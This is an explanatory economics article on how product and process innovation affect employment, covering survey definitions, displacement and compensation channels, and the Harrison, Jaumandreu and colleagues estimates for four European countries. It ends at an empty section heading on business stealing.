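# Product innovation, process innovation and jobs: how the effect of new technology on employment depends on the innovation, the firm and the worker

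## What product and process innovation are, and how each can add or remove jobs

Economists who study technology and employment distinguish between product and process innovation. A product innovation is a new or significantly improved good or service that a firm brings to market. A process innovation is a new or significantly improved way of producing or delivering what a firm sells. Their immediate effects on jobs tend to be opposite, because a better process usually lets a firm make the same output with fewer hours of work, while a new product usually gives its staff more to make. The overall effect on employment also depends on how prices, customers and competitors respond.

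A furniture maker with sixty employees, for example, sells tables and a plain wooden chair. Within two years it installs an automatic cutting line, which does most of the sawing that people used to do, and launches a new chair. The cutting line is a process innovation and the new chair is a product innovation.

### Where the definitions come from

Statistical offices take their definitions from the Oslo Manual, a handbook published jointly by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Under the current edition's chapter *Concepts and definitions for measuring business innovation* (2018), an innovation must differ significantly from what the firm itself did before, and the firm must already have put it on the market or into use.

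An innovation only has to be new to the firm. A furniture maker's first automatic cutting line counts even if every other furniture maker in the country has had one for ten years. A second copy of a machine the firm already owns does not count, and neither does a new colour for an existing chair or a price cut that results only from cheaper timber. A new chair counts even if nobody buys it. Innovation data therefore include late adopters as well as inventors. This is not a serious problem for research on jobs, because a cutting line removes sawing work whether or not it is the first in the country.

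The word "significantly" is less precise. The OECD concedes that the boundary is subjective, because the same change can be minor for a large, research-heavy firm and significant for a small one. Two furniture makers with identical cutting lines could therefore honestly give different answers about whether they had innovated.

The two types also overlap. If the new chair has curved parts that only the automatic line can cut, nobody can clearly say which innovation created the jobs. Rammer (2022), in *Measuring Process Innovation Output*, gives the example of online banking, which lowers a bank's costs and also lets customers bank at any hour. Jaumandreu and Mairesse (2016), in *Disentangling the effects of process and product innovation on cost and demand*, found that both types raised demand among more than 2,400 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2006, whereas the textbook view is that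 product innovation raises demand and process innovation cuts costs. Process innovation did lower the cost of making an extra unit, but not always. They suspect that a process introduced to make a new product may raise costs, though they could not establish this from their data.

One way to deal with the overlap between product and process innovation is to look separately at process-only innovators, firms that report a process innovation but no product innovation in the survey period. In *Does innovation stimulate employment?*, Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2014) found that these firms made up only 7% to 12% of manufacturers in France, Germany, Spain and the UK in 1998–2000. About half or more of the product innovators in each country had also changed their processes.

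### The 2018 regrouping

The previous edition of the manual, from 2005, had four types of innovation: product, process, organisational and marketing. The 2018 edition has two, product innovation and business process innovation. Business process innovation covers six business functions, from production and logistics to administration and sales. The OECD moved organisational changes and most marketing changes into this category, partly because managers had trouble telling organisational innovations from process ones. It moved product design from marketing to product innovation.

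A furniture maker that only overhauls its discount policy can now count as a process innovator, like the one with the cutting line. The new definition had a large effect on the statistics. Rammer reports that 25% of European firms were process innovators in the 2016 survey round, under the old definition, and 41% in the 2018 round, under the new one. The share of product innovators rose from 26% to 30%. In its *Community Innovation Survey 2024* (2025), the French statistical office, Insee, warns of a break in the series.

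In older studies, "process innovation" mostly means changes in production, delivery and supporting systems. Newer data also include changes with no obvious connection to how many people a firm needs, so a weaker average effect on jobs in newer studies could come from the definition alone.

### What firms answer, and who answers

An innovation survey is a questionnaire that asks firms which innovations they introduced. The best known is the EU's Community Innovation Survey, which runs every two years and asks about the preceding three. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1092* (2022) requires it to cover firms with ten or more people in mining, manufacturing, utilities, transport, communications, finance, wholesale trade and a few business services such as engineering and advertising. Countries can choose to include construction, retail, hotels and restaurants. A joinery with nine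 staff is therefore outside the survey, and in many countries so is the shop that sells its chairs.

Ireland's form, the Central Statistics Office (CSO)'s *Community Innovation Survey 2024*, is a typical example. The firm ticks whether it introduced new or improved goods or services in 2022–2024. If it did, it estimates what percentage of its turnover came from them and says whether competitors already offered something similar. It then ticks which of seven kinds of process it changed, including production methods, accounting and marketing. It also gives its average number of employees and its turnover in 2022 and in 2024. Outside the EU, the UK government's *UK Innovation Survey (UKIS) 2025* includes a similar question about processes.

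According to the OECD's *Methods for collecting data on business innovation* (2018), the intended respondent is the chief executive or a senior manager. The Irish form's list of job titles also includes accountant and secretary. Respondents work partly from memory, and the OECD recommends asking about no more than three years because people forget or misdate events. Some also answer "no" to a screening question to avoid the follow-ups. Such errors put innovators into the comparison group and, if they are roughly random, shrink the measured gap between innovators and other firms. Voluntary surveys can also have low response rates. Rammer puts Germany's at about 25% in the years of the EU survey.

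Process innovation is much more common than product innovation in the most recent results. In 2022–2024, 33.6% of Irish firms had a process innovation and 20.2% a product innovation, according to the CSO's *Innovation in Irish Enterprises (IIE) 2024* (2026). In Austria, the figures for the same years were 51.0% and 31.5% (Statistics Austria, 2026). Large firms are more likely to be innovation-active, meaning that they have introduced an innovation or at least worked on one. In 2020–2022, 78% of EU firms with 250 or more employees were innovation-active, compared with 47% of those with 10 to 49, according to Eurostat's *Innovation profiles of enterprises* (2025). This is partly because a large firm has more products and departments in which something can change, so it may count as innovation-active because of a change in a small part of the business.

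### What the answers leave out

Surveys measure the scale of product innovation by its share of turnover, but for process innovation they record only whether a firm introduced any. A firm that automates all its cutting and a firm that buys better invoicing software are both counted as process innovators. Rammer notes that no established measure of the size of a process innovation exists. Since 1994, Germany has tried to measure it by asking manufacturers how far their process innovations reduced average unit costs. Relatively few process innovators reported any saving, many could not put a number on it, and firms that took part often tended to repeat the same figures. Many managers seem not to know how much their process innovations saved.

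The Irish form also omits the purpose of the change. The OECD's *Objectives and outcomes of business innovation* (2018) lists "reduce labour costs per unit of output" among the aims and outcomes that a survey could cover, and recommends collecting data on one or the other. The Irish form covers neither for labour, though it has questions on twelve environmental benefits, including whether innovations saved materials, water or energy. A researcher can learn from the form that the cutting line wastes less wood, but not that the firm bought the line to employ fewer sawyers.

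About workers, the form records only headcount at two dates. If eight sawyers leave and eight designers and salespeople arrive, the recorded headcount does not change. Under EU rules, the share of graduates is an optional item and covers only the final year. Harrison and colleagues wanted to study the make-up of the workforce but could not, because their data did not include it.

### The channels

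Suppose the furniture maker needs twelve people to cut the wood for its current output, but only four with the automatic line. This fall in the labour needed for a given output is called displacement, or sometimes the replacement effect. The labour needed also falls, more slowly, in firms that report no innovation, as staff gain experience and managers improve schedules. Researchers have to separate this efficiency trend from the effect of the machine.

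Each table now costs less to make. If the firm passes some of the saving on to customers, it sells more tables and needs workers, say five, to assemble, finish and deliver the extra ones. These jobs are compensation, the jobs gained when an innovation raises demand. How many jobs the firm adds this way depends on how much of the saving it passes on and how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. If the owner keeps the whole saving as profit, the firm adds none this way.

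The new chair brings compensation in another way, through its own sales. Suppose the firm sells 10,000 a year and one worker makes 500, so the chair creates twenty jobs. If 3,000 of the buyers would otherwise have bought the firm's old chair, six jobs making the old chair are lost. Such losses can be substantial. Harrison and colleagues found that among German manufacturers with new products in 1998–2000, sales of old products fell by 17%, while new products added sales worth 34.5% of the starting total. The new products may not have caused all of this fall, because firms whose old markets are shrinking have more reason to launch something new.

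The new chair may also take more or fewer hours to make than the old one. If the firm designed it around the cutting line, it could take fewer, and then jobs would disappear even if sales stayed the same.

Suppose that 4,000 of the remaining 7,000 buyers would have bought a chair from another furniture maker. Those sales, and the jobs that go with them, are business stealing. The other 3,000 would not have bought a chair at all. Their purchases are market expansion, the sales and jobs that an innovation adds to the industry as a whole. Cheaper tables can also take customers from rivals. Assume that two of the five table jobs come from sales taken from rivals, and that rivals need as many workers per chair as the innovator does.

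| Channel | Change in jobs at the furniture maker | Change in jobs in the furniture industry |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement by the cutting line | −8 | −8 |
| More tables sold at a lower price | +5 | +3 |
| Sales of the new chair | +20 | +12 |
| Lost sales of the firm's old chair | −6 | −6 |
| Total | +11 | +1 |

### One firm, its industry and the economy

The furniture maker gains eleven jobs, but the industry gains only one, because the other ten moved from competitors. Someone who knows only the firm's total could easily overestimate how many jobs automation and the new chair add across the industry.

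Comparing innovators with their rivals can overstate the industry's job gains even further. If an innovator gained eleven jobs and a single rival lost ten, a study that used the rival as its benchmark would find a gap of 21 jobs, although the industry gained only one. In practice the loss spreads over many competitors, so the distortion is smaller but in the same direction. If a rival closes, it may disappear from the data altogether. The samples of Harrison and colleagues contain only firms that existed throughout the period, so they miss both jobs lost in closures and jobs created in new firms. Within that limit, they use an equation that links employment growth to sales of old and new products, and estimate that business stealing accounts for at most a third of the net jobs that product innovators created. That would leave a real gain for the industry.

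These innovations also affect jobs outside the furniture industry. Customers who save money on tables spend it on something else, perhaps in a restaurant, which may then hire. The 3,000 people who would not otherwise have bought a chair have less to spend on other things. Building and servicing the cutting line takes workers, possibly abroad. The eight sawyers may find new work quickly, or at lower pay, or not at all. A questionnaire to furniture makers would not capture these effects, and neither would a perfect count of furniture jobs.

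Much of the dispute over technology and jobs concerns three questions. The first is whether the effect depends on the type of innovation, with new products creating jobs and new processes removing them. The second is whether it depends on the firm and the worker, since the same change may affect a large manufacturer and a small service firm, or a sawyer and a designer, quite differently. The third is why different kinds of study disagree. Innovation surveys tend to show weak displacement that depends on circumstances, while many exposure studies show larger losses. Exposure studies compare regions, industries or occupations by how much a technology such as robots or computers could affect them.

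## Theory: when a cost saving or a new product raises employment

The furniture maker's cutting line removed eight jobs, and the cheaper tables brought five back. A short calculation shows when such a firm would employ more table-makers than before.

### A saving on every input

Take a process innovation that raises the productivity of every input by g per cent, so that labour, timber and machine time all go further in the same proportion. For its current output the firm now needs about g per cent less labour, and its cost per unit falls by about g per cent too. If it passes on part of the saving, its price falls by g times the pass-through. Sales then rise by that price cut times the price elasticity, which is the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by one per cent. Subtracting the labour saved from the extra sales gives:

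change in employment ≈ (price elasticity × pass-through − 1) × g

Employment rises if the elasticity multiplied by the pass-through is more than one.

Suppose g is 10%. With an elasticity of 2 and full pass-through, the price falls by 10%, sales rise by 20% and employment grows by 10%. If the same firm passes on only 40% of the saving, sales rise by 8% and employment falls by 2%. With full pass-through but an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 5% and employment falls by 5%.

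Pass-through here compares the percentage change in price with the percentage change in cost, which matters when a firm sells well above cost. If a table costs €100 to make and sells for €150, a 10% cost saving is worth €10, and passing on all of it cuts the price by only 6.7%. According to *Cost and price inflation* (2023), the same pass-through in euros is smaller in percentage terms where market power is higher.

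### How much reaches the price

In the first years after an innovation, firms often seem to keep most of the cost saving. García, Jaumandreu and Rodríguez (2004), in *Innovation and jobs*, studied 1,286 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 1998, using a survey that, unusually, asks firms how much they changed their prices. They measured innovation by a firm's stock of past research spending, which they updated only when the firm reported an innovation. When this stock grew by 1%, both the labour needed for a given output and the cost of an extra unit fell by about 0.35%.

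The price elasticity was about 2.4, so full pass-through would have added 0.84% to employment, more than twice the displacement. But innovating firms also raised their prices relative to cost by 0.32%, which cancelled nearly the whole price cut. That implies a pass-through of about 9%, and at that rate the formula gives a net loss of roughly 0.3% of jobs. The true loss from process innovation may be smaller, because the 0.32% also covers firms with new products, which have other reasons to charge more.

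Other evidence points the same way, though less strongly. *Pricing under innovation*, which covers 2,300 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006, finds that process innovations tended to leave prices unchanged. *Prices under Innovation* (Jaumandreu and Lin) reports that firms whose costs fall increase their profits by raising the mark-up, the ratio of price to the cost of an extra unit. *Profiting from Innovation* (Cassiman and Vanormelingen, 2013) estimates that process innovation raised the mark-up by 3.8 percentage points on average. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduced the estimated rise to about 1%, and it appeared only in markets with fewer than ten competitors. The mark-up did not change in markets with very many small sellers, as one would expect if competition forced firms to pass on the whole saving.

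Firms also pass on only part of ordinary cost changes. Duprez and Magerman (2019) found that a 10% shock to Belgian firms' import prices changed the producer price index by 2.5%, less than half of what full pass-through would have produced.

Over longer periods, though, prices seem to fall roughly in line with productivity gains. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, calculates that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, while the inflation-adjusted price fell roughly a thousandfold. In steel, output per hour rose more than a hundredfold from 1860 to 2011 and the price fell by a similar proportion. An innovator may keep its saving for some years, but customers eventually seem to get most of it. A study that follows firms for only two or three years could therefore miss much of the compensation.

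### Why the elasticity changes as a market matures

Textiles also show that the same kind of innovation can add jobs in one period and remove them in another. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If American mills supplied a constant share of that cloth, they needed more than three times as many working hours. Employment later fell. The American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of this fall, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

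His explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value them differently. A household might have ten uses, each needing one yard, worth $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1. It buys cloth for every use worth at least the price of a yard. When the price falls from $9 to $8, a cut of 11%, the household goes from buying two yards to three, a rise of 50%. When the price falls from $2 to $1, a cut of 50%, it goes from nine yards to ten, a rise of 11%. Demand is very elastic while cloth is still too expensive for most uses, and barely responds to price once people have most of the cloth they want.

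Bessen shows that this happens with several common ways of distributing the values, including the normal distribution. He treats labour as the only input and assumes competitive markets, in which price follows cost. The percentage change in employment is then productivity growth times the elasticity minus one, as in the formula above with full pass-through. An elasticity measured in a young market is therefore a poor guide to an old one. A furniture maker whose customers already own enough tables should expect a price cut to create fewer jobs than one whose customers are buying their first.

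### An innovation that saves only labour

A cutting line mainly saves labour. It does little for the amount of varnish or screws in a table, and perhaps not much for the timber. Suppose that an innovation cuts the labour per table by g per cent, and that the firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so that it cannot swap one for another. Cost per table now falls by only g times labour's share of total cost. The condition for more jobs becomes much harder to meet:

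change in employment ≈ (price elasticity × pass-through × labour's share of cost − 1) × g

If labour is 30% of cost and a firm passes its full cost saving on to prices, the price elasticity of demand has to exceed about 3.3 for employment to rise. If it passes on only 40%, the elasticity has to exceed about 8.3. If paying for a labour-saving machine uses up half the wage saving, the break-even elasticity at full pass-through doubles to about 6.7.

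The furniture maker's figures fit this pattern. It regained five jobs for every eight it lost, so elasticity, pass-through and labour's share multiply to roughly 0.6. With full pass-through and a 30% labour share, the price elasticity would be about 2. At that elasticity, an innovation that saved all inputs equally would have raised employment.

Assuming fixed proportions is unfavourable to labour because it rules out substitution between inputs. Fabbri (2002) sets out a rule from the economist Daniel Hamermesh that demand for labour depends on demand for the product and on how easily firms can substitute between labour and other inputs. If a better hand saw lets a sawyer cut more in an hour for the same wage, the firm has a reason to use more sawing labour and less of other inputs, which offsets some of the displacement.

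If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms make such swaps, is 0.5, the break-even price elasticity drops from 3.3 to about 2.2. García and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.95 for Spanish manufacturers, with a wide margin of error, which would lower the break-even price elasticity to about 1.1. These lower figures are less reassuring for a machine that takes over the sawing altogether, because firms then replace workers with equipment.

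Some process innovations displace nobody. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, distinguish technology that makes labour more productive from technology that makes other inputs, or all inputs together, more productive. If better planning software lets the furniture maker waste less timber, each table needs as much labour as before, so any extra sales add jobs.

In the following illustrative figures, each innovation reduces the input it affects by 10% per unit of output, the price elasticity of demand is 2, and firms pass the full cost saving on to prices.

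| What the innovation saves | Fall in unit cost | Rise in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10% | 20% | +10% |
| Labour only, at 30% of cost | 3% | 6% | −4% |
| Timber only, at 50% of cost | 5% | 10% | +10% |

A firm with any of these would tick the same box in an innovation survey. An average effect near zero for process innovation could therefore hide large gains in some firms and large losses in others. Unsurprisingly, Hötte and colleagues found mixed results for process innovation in their review of 127 studies of technology and employment.

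### The employment equation

New products need a different calculation because they bring in sales without a price cut. Harrison and colleagues combined product and process innovation in one equation, designed for the data firms report in innovation surveys.

They observe a firm at two dates. At the first, it makes only old products. At the second, it makes old products and perhaps some new ones. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that the firm produces at the lowest possible cost, and that the relative prices of labour and other inputs stay the same. The labour needed for any product is then proportional to its output, Y, divided by the efficiency with which the firm makes it, θ:

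labour for old products at the first date = k × Y₁₁ / θ₁₁

labour for old products at the second date = k × Y₁₂ / θ₁₂

labour for new products at the second date = k × Y₂₂ / θ₂₂

The first subscript marks the product (1 for old, 2 for new) and the second marks the date. The constant k is the same in all three lines because relative input prices do not change.

Employment growth has two parts. The first is growth in the labour used for old products, which for modest changes is roughly the growth in old-product output minus the growth in the efficiency of making it. The second is the labour used for new products as a share of the firm's starting workforce. Dividing the third line by the first cancels k and gives this share as (θ₁₁/θ₂₂) × (Y₂₂/Y₁₁).

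Efficiency in making old products rises by the efficiency trend in every firm, and by more in firms that introduced a process innovation for those products. Writing these two improvements separately, and moving old-product growth to the left, gives the equation:

l − y₁ = α₀ + α₁d + βy₂ + u

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| l | Growth in the firm's employment between the two dates |
| y₁ | Growth in the output of old products |
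| y₂ | Output of new products at the second date, as a share of the firm's total output at the first |
| d | 1 for a process-only innovator, 0 for any other firm |
| α₀ | The efficiency trend with a minus sign: the change in labour for a given old-product output in firms without a process innovation |
| α₁ | The additional change in that labour in process-only innovators; negative if the innovation displaces labour |
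| β | θ₁₁/θ₂₂, the labour needed per unit of new output relative to old |
| u | Unexpected changes in productivity |

An unexpected change in productivity affects both employment and old-product output, so a regression with y₁ on the right would give a biased coefficient on y₁. Moving y₁ to the left avoids this problem, because the derivation sets its coefficient at exactly one and there is no need to estimate it.

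If β is one, new products need as much labour per unit of output as old ones. Employment then rises by 10% when the firm adds new products equal to 10% of its starting output, before counting any lost sales of old products. If β is below one, new products need less labour per unit, and employment grows by less than output. If β is above one, they need more labour per unit. Harrison and colleagues' preferred estimates are close to one.

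Suppose a firm's old-product output falls by 10%, new products add 30%, and the efficiency trend saves 4% of labour. Employment grows by 16% if β is one, 10% if β is 0.8, and 22% if β is 1.2. A β below one slows job growth but does not mean that the new product destroys jobs.

Whether a new product adds jobs depends on how many of its sales replace sales of other products. Three in ten buyers of the furniture maker's new chair would otherwise have bought its old one, so the firm gains jobs if the new chair needs more than 30% of the old chair's labour. The threshold is higher for the industry because another four in ten buyers would have bought from a rival. Total employment in furniture rises only if the new chair needs more than 70% of the labour needed, on average, to make each chair it replaces.

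### Three effects inside one number

The equation isolates displacement by measuring how labour changes for a given output of old products. The compensation from a process innovation works through that output, so it is included in y₁. y₁ also includes independent changes in demand for old products, such as a rise during a boom, and any switching by customers to new products, whether the firm's own or its competitors'.

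A survey records only the total growth in sales of a firm's old products. If those sales grow by 2%, a boom may have added 5% and lower prices 3%, while new products took away 6%. Or demand may have been flat, with lower prices adding the whole 2%. Separating these cases would require data on the firm's own prices and on what its customers would otherwise have bought. The equation alone therefore cannot show how many jobs a process innovation created through lower prices. Nor does α₁ measure the innovation's total effect on jobs, since it covers only displacement.

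The lack of price data also distorts α₁. Surveys record sales in money, and Harrison and colleagues convert them into quantities with industry-wide price indices. If a process innovation cuts a firm's labour needs and costs by 10%, and the firm passes on 60% of the saving while the industry index stays flat, its price falls by 6%. The researcher then underestimates its output growth by six points and finds displacement of only 4%. Harrison and colleagues show that, in general, the estimate shrinks to α₁ times one minus the pass-through. Measured displacement is therefore smallest in the firms that pass on the most, and would vanish with full pass-through. The firm's total employment growth is still correct, because the underestimates of displacement and output growth cancel out.

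Harrison and colleagues set d to zero for a firm with both a new product and a new process, because they assume that the new process serves the new product. If a firm buys a cutting line for its old tables and also launches a chair, the cutting line therefore does not count towards α₁. Harrison and colleagues also warn that a change in relative input prices may show up in the equation as an effect of technology. For example, a firm that replaces workers with machines because wages rose could look like one that became more efficient.

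### Does market power guarantee a net gain?

Harrison and colleagues expect compensation to exceed displacement, although the equation cannot separate out compensation. Most firms have some power over their prices, and Harrison and colleagues argue that such firms face a price elasticity above one. A firm facing a lower elasticity could raise its price, sell less, take in more money and spend less on production, so it would keep raising the price until buyers became more sensitive. If the elasticity is above one, they argue, a cost saving increases sales by more than it reduces labour per unit.

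This holds if price falls by the same percentage as cost and the innovation saves all inputs equally. Price falls by the same percentage as cost if the elasticity stays constant as the price changes, because the most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of cost. Jaumandreu and Mairesse use this pricing rule in their model and call it a strong restriction. Cassiman and Vanormelingen note that in most commonly used models of demand, price falls by a smaller percentage than cost. Harrison and colleagues assume in their model that the innovation saves all inputs equally, but a machine that mainly saves labour does not.

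When a firm has market power, a price elasticity of demand above one is not enough to ensure that a cost saving raises employment. Suppose that a firm is the only seller of a stool that costs €20 to make, and that it sells 100 stools a week minus one for every euro on the price. Its most profitable price is €60, at which it sells 40 stools and faces an elasticity of 1.5. A process innovation then cuts every input per stool by 10%, which lowers the cost to €18. The most profitable price falls to €59, and the firm sells 41 stools. Sales rise by 2.5% but labour per stool falls by 10%, so employment falls by nearly 8%.

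Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour inside the firm can weaken or even outweigh compensation. Unions and managers may turn the gains into higher pay, and owners may use their market power to take more profit. The evidence for the pay effect is weak. García and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant effect of innovation on wages. Van Reenen (1997), in *Employment and Technological Innovation*, found that innovation raised employment in British manufacturing firms for several years, and that industry wages and union power played little role. Profit looks like the bigger obstacle, because the firms García and colleagues studied passed on little of their savings.

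Harrison and colleagues also make a rough check using their own data for France, Germany and the UK. They leave out Spain because its estimate of displacement had the wrong sign. They calculate how much faster old-product sales grew at process-only innovators than at non-innovators, then divide this by the extra displacement at the innovators. The ratio is about 1.4 to 1.5, which they interpret as the price elasticity. Because both figures rely on industry prices, the ratio need not equal the true elasticity, but a ratio above one would still mean that compensation exceeded displacement. The check assumes that lower prices caused all the extra sales, but firms may invest in new processes because their sales are already growing. Prices also rose slightly faster in the industries where process-only innovators were concentrated, so the price data give the assumption little support.

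Even where compensation exceeds displacement, some of it may be temporary. When only one firm cuts its price, it takes customers from rivals, but it loses part of that advantage when they copy the innovation and match the price. García and colleagues estimated that the price elasticity of demand an innovator faces drops from 2.4 to about 1.5 once rivals respond. Before they respond, the firm gains jobs if it passes on more than about 41% of the saving. Afterwards it has to pass on more than 65%.

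## Innovation surveys that separate sales of old and new products

Harrison and colleagues estimated this equation for 19,166 firms in France, Germany, Spain and the UK. About two thirds were manufacturers and the rest were service firms. The data come from the third round of the Community Innovation Survey, which covered 1998–2000.

The method relies on firms' estimates of how much of their turnover comes from new products to split sales growth into a part from new products and a part from old ones. Suppose a firm's turnover rose from €10 million to €12 million, and a quarter of the €12 million came from new products. New products brought in €3 million, or 30% of starting sales, while sales of old products fell 10%, from €10 million to €9 million.

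### Which firms grew

| Manufacturing, 1998–2000 | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms: non-innovators | 47.7% | 41.5% | 55.4% | 60.5% |
| Share of firms: process-only innovators | 7.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| Share of firms: product innovators | 45.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| Employment growth: non-innovators | 7.0% | 2.4% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Employment growth: process-only innovators | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 8.0% |
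| Employment growth: product innovators | 9.8% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| Product innovators: change in old-product sales | −2.3% | −17.0% | −13.7% | −21.2% |
| Product innovators: new-product sales, relative to 1998 sales | 17.3% | 34.5% | 39.4% | 35.1% |

Innovating manufacturers added staff faster than other manufacturers in every country, and process-only innovators did so nearly as fast as firms with new products. New products made more of a difference in services. German service firms with new products increased their staff by 16.9%, compared with 6.1% for process-only innovators and 5.9% for non-innovators. In French services, staff grew by 9.9% at process-only innovators and 14.2% at non-innovators.

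These comparisons do not establish a cause. A firm that expects more orders has a reason to launch products and a reason to hire.

### German manufacturing, worked by hand

The averages for German manufacturers with new products show how the equation works. These firms' sales of old products fell by 17.0%, while prices in their industries rose by 1.3%, so the quantity of old products they sold fell by about 18.3%. New products added 34.5% to sales. If a new product needs as much labour per unit of output as an old one (β = 1), employment should have grown by 34.5 − 18.3 = 16.2%. It grew by 8.9%. The difference of 7.3 points is the efficiency trend, about 3.6% a year.

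When β is 1, this remainder is just sales growth after inflation minus employment growth, so the same sum works for every group:

| Labour saved per unit of sales, manufacturing, 1998–2000 | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-innovators | 1.5% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Process-only innovators | 2.8% | 13.3% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Product innovators | 2.8% | 7.3% | 5.8% | 8.7% |

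German firms that introduced only process innovations saved six percentage points more labour than German non-innovators, which looks like displacement. In Spain, firms that introduced only process innovations saved less labour than non-innovators.

The figures for product innovators show why the estimate of β is close to 1. If new products had needed a fifth less labour than old ones, German product innovators would have saved about 14% rather than 7.3%.

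### Estimating β

Averages can mislead if innovators cluster in industries where efficiency is rising quickly anyway. Harrison and colleagues therefore ran regressions that allow for differences between industries. An ordinary regression gave a β of 0.77 to 0.87 in manufacturing, which would mean that new products needed 13% to 23% less labour than old ones. The researchers thought these estimates were too low. The survey records new-product sales in money, and the unknown price differences between new and old products add random error, which pulls an estimated effect towards zero.

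To correct for this, they used an instrument, a second variable that is correlated with the true output of new products but not with the errors. The survey asks firms to rate how much their innovations widened their range of products, on a scale from 0 to 3. A firm that wanted a wider range has probably spent more on development and marketing, so its new products should sell better. But the added products could be more expensive or cheaper than the old ones, so the rating should have little relation to price. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 5 to 15 percentage points more new-product sales. The second regression uses only the differences in new-product sales that the rating predicts.

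| Estimates with the instrument (standard errors in brackets) | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: α₀, efficiency trend | −3.5 (0.8) | −7.0 (1.4) | −6.1 (0.9) | −6.3 (0.9) |
| Manufacturing: α₁, process-only innovation | −1.3 (1.6) | −6.2 (2.9) | +2.5 (1.8) | −3.5 (1.9) |
| Manufacturing: β | 0.98 (0.06) | 1.01 (0.07) | 1.02 (0.04) | 0.99 (0.05) |
| Services: α₀, efficiency trend | −5.3 (2.5) | −3.4 (3.1) | −4.0 (2.3) | −5.5 (1.6) |
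| Services: α₁, process-only innovation | −1.5 (3.5) | +1.5 (3.1) | −0.4 (3.4) | +3.2 (3.5) |
| Services: β | 1.16 (0.13) | 0.92 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.08) | 1.05 (0.06) |

Economists usually treat an estimate as different from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error. By the same rule, the estimate of β is not statistically different from 1 in any of the eight samples.

Harrison and colleagues tested the instrument by adding two others: how important customers were as a source of ideas, and whether the firm did research continuously. All three gave consistent results. They also tried a set of instruments that should fail the test because it included improved quality, which tends to raise prices. The test rejected that set in German and Spanish manufacturing and in most of the service samples. For German manufacturers, they could also use research spending from earlier years as an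 instrument, which gave a β of 1.02. These tests detect disagreement between instruments, so they would miss an error that all the instruments share.

One such error seems likely, because new products often cost more than old ones. Hall, Lotti and Mairesse (2006), in *Employment, Innovation, and Productivity*, show that without separate prices for new products, the regression estimate combines how much labour a new product takes with how much more it costs. If the furniture maker's new chair takes 20% more labour than the old one and sells for 20% more, the estimate is 1. An instrument can correct for price differences that vary at random between firms, but not for an average premium on new products.

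A safer reading of β is therefore that a euro of new sales supports about as much employment as a euro of old sales. That is enough for counting jobs, but it does not establish that firms make new products as efficiently as old ones, which is how Harrison and colleagues interpret β.

### Where new processes displaced labour

The evidence of displacement is clearest in Germany. Manufacturers there that changed only their processes needed 6.2% less labour for the same output of old products, on top of the 7.0% saved by the general trend. The true value of the 6.2% estimate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 12%. The estimate for British manufacturing is 3.5%, just under twice its standard error. The French estimate of 1.3% is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

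The Spanish estimate is positive, which taken literally means new processes raised the labour needed. Harrison and colleagues suspect that industry-wide price indices hid the displacement, because prices rose fastest in Spain and process innovators there may have passed on much of their savings to customers. Passing on savings can explain an estimate near zero, but not easily a positive one, which would require firms to cut prices by more than their costs fell. Chance is a simpler explanation, as the estimate is only 1.4 times its standard error.

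The same price problem probably makes the German figure too small. If German firms passed on 40% of their savings, an estimate of 6.2% corresponds to true displacement of about 10%. If they passed on only 9%, as the figures from García and colleagues imply for Spanish manufacturers, true displacement would be 6.8%.

Harrison and colleagues found no displacement in services in any country, but they could easily have missed it. Only 7% to 9% of service firms were process-only innovators, and the price data were poor, with a single index for all French services. The standard errors were above 3, so the method could reliably detect displacement only if it reached 6% or 7%.

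α₁ is also limited because it leaves out firms that had both a new process and a new product. In German manufacturing, 27.4% of firms had both and only 10.2% had a new process alone, so α₁ covers roughly a quarter of the firms that changed their processes, compared with under half in the UK.

Hall and colleagues tested how much this matters using Italian data. They first assumed that all new processes at product innovators applied to old products, then that all applied to new ones. They found no measurable displacement under either assumption. This is reassuring, although they also found none at Italian firms that introduced only new processes.

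### Adding up average job growth

Harrison and colleagues then combined the estimates with the share of firms of each kind to see where average employment growth came from. German process-only innovators, for instance, lost 6.2% of their jobs to displacement but made up only 10.2% of manufacturers, so displacement at these firms lowered average employment growth by 0.6 percentage points.

| Contribution to average employment growth in manufacturing, percentage points | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
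|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency trend | −1.9 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
| Displacement at process-only innovators | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sales growth at firms without new products | +4.8 | +6.0 | +12.2 | +9.0 |
| Product innovators: new sales minus lost old sales | +5.5 | +8.0 | +7.4 | +4.8 |
| Average employment growth | 8.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 6.6 |

The efficiency trend removed far more jobs than the process innovations that firms reported. Some of that trend may come from new technology that firms did not report as an innovation, such as a second copy of a machine they already owned. The trend also includes any labour that product innovators saved by using new processes to make old products. The small figures for displacement therefore do not mean that technology as a whole displaced few workers.

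Sales growth more than offset the combined effect of the trend and process innovation in every country except Germany, where average employment would have fallen by about two points without the product innovators. In services, product innovators added 5.4 to 8.0 points, similar to manufacturing, but growth at other firms usually added much more, including 18.5 points in Spain and 15.5 in the UK.

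These contributions show where growth happened but not what caused it. The figures for product innovators include all their sales growth, even growth they would have had without a new product.

### Business stealing and market expansion

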